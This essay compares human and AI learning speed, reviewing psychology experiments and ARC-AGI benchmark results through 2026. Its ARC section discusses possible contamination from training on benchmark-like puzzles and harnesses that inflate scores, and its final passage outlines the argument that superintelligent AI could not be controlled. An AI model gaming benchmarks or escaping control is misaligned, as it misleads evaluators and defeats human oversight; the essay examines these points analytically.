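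Henrich accepts this. He thinks that culture and genes evolved together, because as useful knowledge built up, people who were better at learning from others had more surviving children. This may be why people copy more faithfully than other apes do. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a transparent box, and included some steps that plainly did nothing. The chimpanzees mostly left those steps out, while the children copied them. Skipping steps is more sensible when opening a transparent box, but copying them all is safer when preparing cassava, because it is hard to see which steps matter.

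Lewis Dean and colleagues tested how well knowledge builds up in groups, using a puzzle box with three stages, each harder and better rewarded than the last. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it in much less time. The successful children had usually taught and copied one another and shared their rewards.

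Culture can explain why people today can do so much more than people 50,000 years ago, who probably had similar brains, but it can't by itself explain why humans built up so much more culture than chimpanzees did. A performance definition counts skills that took thousands of years to develop as part of a person's intelligence, whereas a learning definition measures how readily that person learns them. Part of that learning speed also comes from culture, because people inherit ways of learning, such as writing and going to school.

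## How fast do people learn, and do more intelligent people learn faster?

People who score well on intelligence tests tend to learn complicated new material faster, but the link is moderate, and researchers have found almost no link for some kinds of learning. People of all abilities can learn certain new tasks in minutes, largely because they already know many things that help.

### Do clever people gain more from practice?

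If intelligence is the capacity to acquire capacity, as Woodrow put it in 1921, people with high test scores should improve more with practice. The 1994 experts' statement drafted by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson implies a weaker prediction, because it treats quick learning as only one part of intelligence.

Woodrow later collected evidence on the question himself. For *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (1938), he had 56 people practise seven tasks for 39 days. The tasks were adding rows of long numbers, solving anagrams, reproducing patterns of spots, crossing out letters according to fiddly rules, estimating lengths, replacing letters with digits, and drawing little five-line "gates" as fast as possible. People improved a great deal. In the adding task, for example, the average score rose from 47 correct digits to 86. But in six of the seven tasks, improvement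 was almost unrelated to intelligence test scores. The exception was crossing out letters, where the correlation was 0.38. There was also no sign of a general talent for improvement, since no single factor was common to the gains on all seven tasks.

In 1946 Woodrow reviewed this and similar experiments and concluded that the ability to learn is not the same as the ability that intelligence tests measure.

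That conclusion relies heavily on *gain scores*, which are final scores minus initial ones and have several problems. Woodrow recognised that raw points may not be equal units. If points near the top are harder to gain and intelligent people start higher, raw gains will understate how much they learn. He also noticed that an ability can raise someone's gain only if it adds more to their score on the last day than on the first. If intelligence adds ten points on both days, it doesn't affect the gain.

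Chance is another problem. Subtracting one score from another removes much of the real difference between people but keeps the random errors in both. Let *r* be the reliability of each score (the share of its variation that isn't due to chance) and *c* the correlation between initial and final scores. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out, then:

reliability of the gain = (*r* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

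With *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.7, the reliability of the gain is 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation in gains is noise. A true correlation of 0.5 between intelligence and learning would then appear as about 0.29.

Woodrow largely avoided this by averaging scores over several days, which raised their reliability to about 0.94. The same formula then gives 0.8, so noise isn't a good explanation of his result. The units are a more serious problem, and he expected better ones to change his conclusions considerably. With only 56 people, a true correlation of 0.2 could also easily have come out near zero.

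His tasks may have been too easy. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009) suggest in *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed* that early researchers found little connection between intelligence and learning because their learning tests didn't require complex thought.

### An "astonishing regularity"

In 1976 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom suggested that, in ideal conditions, students would all learn at about the same rate. Researchers who tested this soon afterwards found large differences. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, used far more data and reached a conclusion close to Bloom's.

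The study used 27 sets of records from educational software, covering 1.3 million attempts at problems by nearly 7,000 students. The subjects included maths, science, languages and computing, and the students ranged from primary school to university. The software recorded whether a student got each step right on the first try, and researchers had labelled each step with the skill it required.

Their model draws a straight line for each student and skill:

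log-odds of a correct answer = starting point + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

*Log-odds* are another way of writing a probability. A student with an 80% chance of being right has odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The starting point and the learning rate each combine an overall average, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill. The typical learning rate was 0.09, so each attempt typically multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.09.

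A typical student got about 65% of answers right at the first attempt and needed around seven attempts to reach 80%. Starting points varied a lot. A student a quarter of the way up the ranking for initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, and a student three-quarters of the way up needed about 4. When Koedinger and colleagues ranked students by learning rate instead and gave them all the same starting point, the student a quarter of the way up needed 8 attempts and the student three-quarters of the way up needed 7.

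Koedinger and his colleagues concluded that gaps in achievement come mainly from differences in opportunities to learn. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, he tells students that anyone who keeps at it "will make just as much progress as anyone else".

Other researchers have found the same pattern with the same kind of model. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, used records from over 15,000 pupils learning geometry with maths tutoring software. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, analysed about 366,000 attempts at AI-written exercises. Their figures were 12 and 3 attempts for starting knowledge, against 8 and 7 for learning rate. Both teams work for the companies that make the software, though Beauchesne and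 colleagues have published their data. Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, followed 462 chemistry students at community colleges. Students with weaker maths started further behind in chemistry but gained almost as much from each attempt as the others.

### How alike are the learning rates?

The maths teacher and writer Justin Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that the rates aren't as similar as the word "astonishing" suggests. The middle half of students spanned 0.018 around a typical rate of 0.09, so a student at the top of that range gained about 0.099 per attempt and one at the bottom about 0.081. The first student was 22% faster, and this comparison leaves out the half of the class who were further from the average.

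The full spread is probably wider than this. When a student has few records, the model pulls its estimate of that student's learning rate towards the average, which makes students look more alike. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) refitted the model to 26 of the datasets and used its estimate of the underlying spread, which doesn't have this problem. The median standard deviation was 0.025. If learning rates follow a bell curve centred on 0.09, a student who is faster than 95% of the others gains about 0.13 per attempt, more than two and a half times the gain of about 0.05 for a student who is slower than 95%.

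Even so, the starting point matters more than learning speed for any single skill. Starting points differed by 0.83 across the middle half of students, and a difference in speed of 0.018 per attempt would take 46 attempts to produce a gap that large. Most students reach 80% long before that. But the starting point for one skill partly depends on how well a student learned the previous ones, so small differences in speed could accumulate over years of school and appear as differences in initial knowledge.

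Skycak's second objection is that the model mistakes learning that happens before the first question for prior knowledge. Suppose two students who know nothing about fractions read the same explanation. One understands it immediately and gets 80% right from the start, while the other gets 50%. If both then improve equally with each attempt, the model will estimate the same learning rate for both and attribute the first student's lead to prior knowledge, even though the lead came entirely from learning.

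Lee and colleagues found that the result also depends on which attempts the model includes. They refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible for 20 datasets. The estimated spread in starting points hardly changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates increased in 18 of the 20, and the median increase was 118%.

One likely reason is that learning curves flatten. Suppose Priya gains 0.3 per attempt for ten attempts and Tom gains 0.2, after which neither improves. Over ten attempts, their average gains differ by 0.1. Over forty attempts, the averages are 0.075 and 0.05, so the difference shrinks to 0.025 even though their learning hasn't changed. Long runs of practice also make up most of the data. In one dataset, 16% of the runs supplied 80% of the attempts. Some tutoring programs add to the problem by moving students on once they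 have mastered a skill, so the fastest learners leave the least data.

Lee and colleagues don't claim that students really differ a lot in how fast they learn. There is no special reason to treat the first ten attempts as the true measure, and using few attempts makes the estimated slope less certain. But the replications applied much the same straight-line model to the same kind of records, so they have the same weakness.

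The model measures learning per attempt, not per minute, so a student who takes five minutes over each problem can have the same learning rate as one who takes thirty seconds. The software also breaks each subject into small steps, gives hints and corrects mistakes immediately. The results are good evidence that most students keep improving with this help, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they would learn from a dull textbook or work out for themselves which skills they needed.

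### When everyone starts from nothing

Psychologists can avoid gain scores by teaching people something none of them already knows. In 2018 Christopher Zerr and colleagues asked English speakers to learn 45 Lithuanian words. Participants studied the words with their English meanings, then took repeated tests until they got each word right once. Some needed far more rounds than others. Those who learned fastest also remembered more words later, even though they had spent less time studying.

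The differences in learning speed were stable. In a group of 281 people, those who learned quickly in one session tended to learn quickly in another about 30 hours later. In a smaller study, Zerr and colleagues retested 46 people after three years and found their speed still fairly consistent. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone learns at the same rate, at least when memorising words.

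Whether intelligent people do this faster seems to depend on how complicated the material is. Kaufman and colleagues gave 169 sixth-form students two tasks. In one, they learned 30 ordinary pairs of words. In the other, each of ten words had three partners, and a letter determined which partner was correct. "LAB" might go with "PUN" for the letter A, "TRY" for B and "EGG" for C. In this much harder task, the students remembered on average about 3 of the 30 combinations after the first round and about 19 after the fourth.

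Scores on the harder task correlated at about 0.33 with *g*, the factor that summarises what different mental tests have in common. The correlation for the ordinary pairs was slightly lower, at 0.27 to 0.29. In both tasks, scores from the first round predicted *g* less well than scores from later rounds, perhaps because almost everyone was struggling at first. *Learning of three-term contingencies correlates with Raven scores* describes an earlier experiment with the same hard task, in which scores correlated at about 0.5 with scores on a test of visual puzzles. Memorising simple pairs or lists had no clear relationship with puzzle scores. A correlation of 0.5 means that puzzle scores predict a quarter of the variation in learning, so many people with ordinary scores could still learn very fast.

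Kaufman and colleagues found that learning still helped to predict *g* after they had allowed for speed on simple tasks and for *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. Working memory therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, but it could still matter, because someone who can keep more of the combinations in mind at once should find them easier to learn. In *Contributions of associative learning to age and individual differences in fluid intelligence*, Tamez, Myerson and Hale studied adults aged 30 to 80 and suggested that working memory affects how well people learn complicated associations, which in turn affects how well they solve unfamiliar problems. This model fitted their data adequately, but correlations like these can't show which ability causes which.

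The task might instead measure how well people *retrieve* what they have learned. Davies (2011), in *The relation between complex associative learning and fluid intelligence*, tested this with 85 students, who first learned sentences such as "the teacher is in the church". People usually take longer to recognise a sentence about someone they have associated with several places, because the memories compete. The size of this delay didn't explain why the better learners also did better at the puzzles.

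Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain why more intelligent people learn faster. In the word-learning study *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking*, the ability to solve new problems predicted how many words people learned, while acquired knowledge had no clear effect of its own.

These experiments reach different answers partly because they measure different things:

| | What people learn | What counts as learning fast | Link with ability |
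|---|---|---|---|
| Woodrow | Simple tasks they can already do | A large gain over 39 days | Almost none with intelligence tests, except in one task |
| Koedinger and colleagues | Small school skills, with feedback and often hints | A large improvement per attempt | In chemistry, almost none with maths preparation |
| Zerr and colleagues | Foreign words new to everyone | Few rounds before getting each word right | Fast learners also remember more |
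| Kaufman and colleagues | Arbitrary combinations of words | Many words recalled after the same number of rounds | About 0.3 with *g* |

Anyone who defines intelligence as learning speed therefore has to say which kind of learning they mean. A clever person may have little advantage in drawing gates but a larger one in learning thirty word combinations that follow no pattern. None of these experiments tests how well someone handles a new kind of task with hardly any instruction, which is what Chollet's definition is mostly about.

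### Learning a letter from one example

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) studied an extreme case of fast learning, in which people learn from a single example. They collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, some real and some invented. They showed people one unfamiliar character and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People chose wrong about 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for random guessing.

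The three researchers had an explanation of how this is possible. Someone drew each character with a few pen strokes, and people who see it can usually imagine how. Two drawings of the same character may look quite different and still come from the same strokes in the same arrangement. Once a person has worked out the strokes, they can recognise the character in other handwriting and write it themselves.

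The researchers built a program that worked this way. It represented each character as a recipe for drawing it, and before the test it had been trained on how people drew the characters of 30 other alphabets. Its error rate was about 3.3%, slightly lower than people's, while a standard neural network of the time had an error rate of 13.5%. These scores are now dated, but one of the checks is still informative. When the researchers disrupted what the program had learned from the earlier alphabets, its error rate rose to more than 10%. The program had needed only one example of each new character because it had already been trained on a great many examples of other characters.

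The same goes for the adults in the experiment, who had been reading and writing since childhood. A tester who counted only the experience given in the experiment would correctly record that they learned a new concept from one example, but would leave out most of the experience that helped them learn it.

People who use their knowledge of pen strokes to learn an unfamiliar alphabet are still learning, and their ability to do this is impressive. Nobody is born with that knowledge, so it must come from earlier learning. But because they already have it, how fast they learn a fifty-first alphabet doesn't measure how fast they would have learned their first.

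### A video game with the familiar cues removed

Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps by taking some of it away. They made a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. People weren't told the goal, and they took about two minutes to finish the game.

Most players know without being told that ladders are for climbing, that keys open doors, and that it is best to stay away from spikes and angry-looking creatures. The researchers made versions of the game that worked in exactly the same way but looked different:

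- When plain coloured squares replaced the objects, people took about four minutes.
- When dangerous things looked attractive and useful things looked dangerous, they took about six.
- When it was hard to tell which parts of the screen were objects at all, they took nearly eight.

In a version that removed many of these cues at once, the time rose to more than twenty minutes. Players also died far more often in the altered games, because they had to find out what was dangerous by touching it.

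The researchers concluded that the most general knowledge helps most. Knowing what a key does helps less than knowing that the world contains separate objects, that these are worth investigating, and that things which look the same usually behave the same. A learning program from the period did about as well on most of the altered versions as on the original, because it had no prior knowledge of things like ladders for the changes to disrupt.

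This experiment shows a problem with subtracting a learner's starting score to correct for prior knowledge. Players of both versions started with no progress in a game they had never seen. Their prior knowledge made them learn faster, because they knew what to try first and what to ignore, but it didn't raise their starting score. Two learners who both score zero on a new task may therefore have brought very different amounts of relevant knowledge to it.

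The altered game didn't remove everything people knew. They still understood that pressing keys would move something on the screen, that a game has a goal, and that a wall that was there a moment ago is probably still there. They also knew how to plan and when to try something different. So twenty minutes isn't how long a person without priors would take, and no experiment on adults could measure that.

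### Fifteen minutes, or twenty years?

Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly people learn old Atari games such as *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. People could play quite well within about 15 minutes. They played better at first if they had read the instructions or watched someone else play for two minutes, neither of which would have helped the learning programs of the time.

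The best-known of those programs was DQN, which Google DeepMind described in 2015. It practised each game for the equivalent of about 924 hours, or 38 days without a break, which is nearly 3,700 times as long as 15 minutes. People often cited comparisons like this as proof that humans are vastly better learners than machines.

But DQN started each game with almost no built-in information, not even that the screen showed objects. A twenty-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, more than 120 times what DQN got. Counting all of it would be as misleading as counting none, since most of it doesn't help with jumping between ice floes. The relevant part would include seeing, judging distances, predicting where moving things will go and, for many people, playing other games.

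Tsividis and colleagues later tested the importance of this knowledge by giving some of it to a machine. In 2021 they described a program with built-in ideas about objects, physical contact and agents that pursue goals. It explored each new game by forming theories about what the objects did, and it learned a set of 90 simple games about as efficiently as people did. This shows that a machine could learn these games at human speed if it had both suitable prior knowledge and a good way of using it, though it doesn't prove that people learn in the same way.

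Good priors and an efficient learning method are hard to separate in people, because nobody can wipe an adult's memory. Experimenters can reduce differences in prior knowledge by using material that is new to everyone, as Zerr and colleagues did with Lithuanian, although a Latvian speaker would have had a considerable advantage. They can also remove cues one at a time and see how much each matters. When neither is possible, they should report the learner's relevant abilities and experience along with the learning time. For a new game, that might be 15 minutes for an adult who can see, has used a keyboard and has played other video games, with a note of whether they had watched anyone else play.

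## Do AI systems now learn new tasks as fast as people do?

In one kind of unfamiliar game, the best AI systems now need fewer moves than people to work out the rules and win. But they were trained on far more text than any person has read, and it is much less clear that they can keep what they learn.

The main evidence comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started in 2024. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and has built tests to match this definition.

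### From puzzles to games

Each puzzle in Chollet's original ARC set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules, and its puzzles take people about five minutes each.

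*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the foundation's 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

Practice may explain part of that rise. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. In its tests, Google's Gemini 3 matched colours to numbers as ARC puzzles do, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

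ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Cues like these made Dubey's ladder game easy for adults. The games still rely on core knowledge, as Chollet's earlier puzzles did. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

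### What a score means

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player on how many moves it needs. For each level that the AI completes:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

The foundation caps this slightly above 100%, so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for many bad levels. If the human figure is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

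An AI can therefore get a low score by taking too many moves as well as by failing levels. If it finished every level of every game but took four times as many moves as people, it would score only 6.25%.

The foundation got its human figures by testing 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person saw a game only once. The launch announcement, ARC Prize (2026), gave the human score as 100%, which means only that at least two people beat each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (about 42%) reached the end. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the scale used for AI.

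The human figure for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. In one public game, only two of the twelve players finished, so the standard for the last level comes from those two. Excluding people who got stuck makes the standard harder to meet than "the median person" suggests, although having so few players also makes it less reliable.

### The scores from March to December 2026

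The best score on the games at launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, using the foundation's original method of comparing AI with the second-best human player on each level. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize tested it with two *harnesses*, which are programs that manage a model's memory, tools and repeated calls. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the "Provider Adapter", uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next.

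| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

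The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Entries had to run offline, which ruled out the big commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team Fields Model won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

Some figures in OpenAI's September announcement changed after it went online. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* lists five: Astra's rate of false statements, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test, and three scores for Anthropic's models. None was an ARC-AGI-3 result. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while OpenAI published 99.9%, but ARC Prize's table includes both scores, for different reasoning settings.

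### Is the harness part of the learner?

A language model doesn't remember its last move on its own. Each time it has to act, the harness sends it a record of the game so far, and the model can use only what is in that record.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble in July to this record. After every move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it repeatedly had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model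 produced about a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a common set-up without company-specific settings so that models are compared fairly. ARC Prize has published results for both harnesses since September.

If the aim is to compare AI with people, it seems fair to count memory as part of the learner and let the model remember its own reasoning. The human testers kept their memories from one move to the next. A person who forgot every thought after each move, and had only a few notes, would probably do badly too. Whether the model remembers its reasoning matters more than how hard it thinks. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best score with the standard harness.

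Some harnesses contain advice about how to win. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Some of the credit for the 97.1% should go to the people who built the harness, just as Chollet credits a chess program's skill to its programmer. A simple check is to see whether a harness also helps with tasks its designers had never seen. OpenAI's two settings are more likely to pass this check because OpenAI built them for long conversations in general.

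The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model chooses what to write down. Fable 5.2 does this better than GPT-6.2 Astra, though Astra scores higher when both keep their reasoning. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other doesn't make sense. Many reports did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including one by TNW, as it later acknowledged. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

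ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no computer to program and no scratch pad, so this run can't show how Astra compares with people under the same conditions.

### Could the models have practised?

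ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores off the internet and requires AI companies to agree not to store them. It accepts that some information may still leak over time, because it has to send the games to the companies' computers. The larger worry is that developers could train their systems on similar games. They have had the 25 public games since March and could generate thousands more in the same style.

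Outsiders can't see what a company trained its model on, so they can't tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement came from such practice. The designers made the private games differ from the public ones, which should make practice less useful. Skill at ARC's puzzles also hasn't carried over automatically to its games. Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

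If Astra did practise on similar games, it resembles Veteran, the well-practised system in the earlier example. It would still learn these games quickly, but that would be weaker evidence of how quickly it could learn something of a different kind.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Its definition of AGI refers to *any* skill a human can acquire, but all 135 games have fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of possible moves. Learning to run a restaurant or look after a toddler is quite different. The foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

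### Few moves, but a lot of computing

*Efficiency* can refer to the use of several different resources, and a system may use little of one but a lot of another. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves. The foundation argues that the number of moves is a good proxy for other kinds of efficiency, because a player who needs few moves sees less of the game, takes fewer risks and can't be trying everything blindly. But how long a model thinks between moves doesn't affect its score.

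The test on which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers, who were from San Francisco, $115 for a session of about nine games, which is $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did with the public games, a finished game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

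That comparison depends on what the price includes. The testers were paid mostly for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra's price is what OpenAI charges customers, and it covers much more than electricity. Prices also fall quickly, so the ratio may not last long.

Two systems can rank in opposite orders on skill and cost. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that looks for short rules to account for the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. The 2025 competition winner had nearly twice the success rate, 24% on a different, private set, but cost more than 5,000 times as much, at $0.20 per puzzle.

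The amount of computing also depends on how a system stores what it has seen. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that PRO-LONG saved each game's history in an external log and retrieved only the relevant parts. The model processed between a sixth and a quarter as much text as it did with two specialised harnesses, for similar scores. This reduction wouldn't show up in a count of moves.

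### How many words does it take?

Astra may need fewer moves than a person to learn a game, but it has had far more training of other kinds. The easiest way to compare the amounts of training is to count words.

Recordings from wearable devices suggest that American children hear around 12,000 adult words a day, or about 4.5 million a year. Estimates for very talkative families are more than twice as high. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, use 100 million words as a generous estimate of how many a child has heard by age 13.

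AI companies rarely say how much text their newest models are trained on, but Meta reported that it trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as the 13-year-old has heard.

One reply is that children learn from much more than words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the two optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That makes around 10^14 bytes, somewhat more than all the text used to train Llama 3. But much of this adds nothing new, because what someone sees mostly stays the same from one second to the next. And children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words. Sight might matter more for a game about moving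 shapes around a grid.

Another reply is that evolution did much of a child's learning in advance. It did give children some useful priors, but the human genome has only about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Children therefore can't inherit anything like a large store of facts.

Models can also learn some skills from less data. The best entries in the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, trained on no more than 100 million words, though with many passes over the same text. On tests of grammar and simple understanding, they beat some models trained on trillions of words. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, a tiny model that its developers trained from scratch solved 35.69% of one set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But nobody has trained a model on only as many words as a child encounters and got anything like the general competence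 of a 13-year-old.

Whether Astra or a person looks faster therefore depends on when we start counting. Astra is ahead of the typical tester if we count from the first move of a new game, but the person is far ahead on language if we count from the first word either of them ever encountered. We can't use Chollet's formula to decide which is faster, because nobody knows how much of what Astra has read is relevant to the games.

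### Learning outside the grid

Few studies directly compare how quickly people and AI learn new tasks. In one of the best, from 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and about 400 example sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. There is almost no Kalamang on the internet, so the model could hardly have known it already. It then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

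This comparison was with one person, and the model may not have learned the way it seemed to. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such a grammar book came from its example sentences rather than its explanations, though a human student would miss a lot by ignoring the explanations.

Newly released games are another possible test. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But that data could have included a lot about the original *Slay the Spire*, and there was no human newcomer to compare the model with.

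AI systems do less well on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch AI's trial of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the best overall scores on its index of AI capabilities. The trial tested performance, not learning speed, so it doesn't contradict the ARC-AGI-3 results. It does suggest that learning a small game quickly is not enough to make a system good at an employee's work.

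### Does the learning last?

A language model stores what it learned in training in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The weights normally stay the same when it plays an ARC-AGI-3 game. Anything it learns about the game is stored only in its *context* (the text it is currently processing) and in any files it has saved. Without that context and those files, the model would have to learn the game again.

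*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that learned each game entirely in this way. It tried a few moves at a time to test its guesses, then saved the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any programs worth reusing. When the context filled up, it could carry on from these files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without changing any weights in response to the test games.

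This kind of learning is not enough, according to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that an intelligent system has to keep learning from what happens to it, as people and animals do, with no separate training phase. Developers can't teach a system everything in advance, because each job and each life is full of details that nobody could have put in the training data. Patel had made a similar point by imagining a student who tries the saxophone once, plays badly and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played either. However good the notes become, none of the students will learn to play well.

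Changing the weights after training is possible, but the same weights store many different things, so adjusting them for a new task can damage what the model already knew. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024, Sutton and colleagues trained a standard network on thousands of small picture-sorting tasks, one after another. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th. Continually resetting a few of the network's least-used parts prevented the decline.

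Other researchers have reduced the forgetting. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested how well it still answered older questions. Ordinary retraining reduced its score on those questions by 89%. When they changed only the small parts of its memory most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. This is a big improvement, but people can usually learn new facts without forgetting that much of what they already knew.

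The main reply to Sutton is that models may not need to change their weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that a context could be extended to 100 million words, which he said was roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. A model with that much context could look back over years of work. Frieder's system suggests that a model can do a lot with a much shorter context if it also keeps good notes.

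Notes work best for things that are easy to put into words, such as the rules of a game or how a customer likes their invoices. They seem less promising for skills like a chess master's, who recognises thousands of patterns at a glance and couldn't list most of them. A model that had to look up each pattern would be slower and might not know which one to look for. But language models have already learned a huge number of patterns in training, so they may need notes only for what is specific to a job. It is unclear how many jobs could be learned this way.

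ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether AI systems now learn new tasks as fast as people do, because the notes a model makes in one game don't carry over to the next. The human testers had an advantage, since they played about nine games in a session and could get used to the format. A better test would give people and AI systems a hundred games in a row, measure whether they needed fewer moves as they went along, and then have them replay the first game.

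## Does the choice of definition change the argument that AI is dangerous?

The choice of definition affects how we should test AI systems and what counts as an intelligence explosion. It matters less to the basic argument that AI is dangerous, which depends on what a machine can do and which goals it pursues, whether or not we call it intelligent.

### Does the argument change its meaning halfway?

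Two philosophers, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction.

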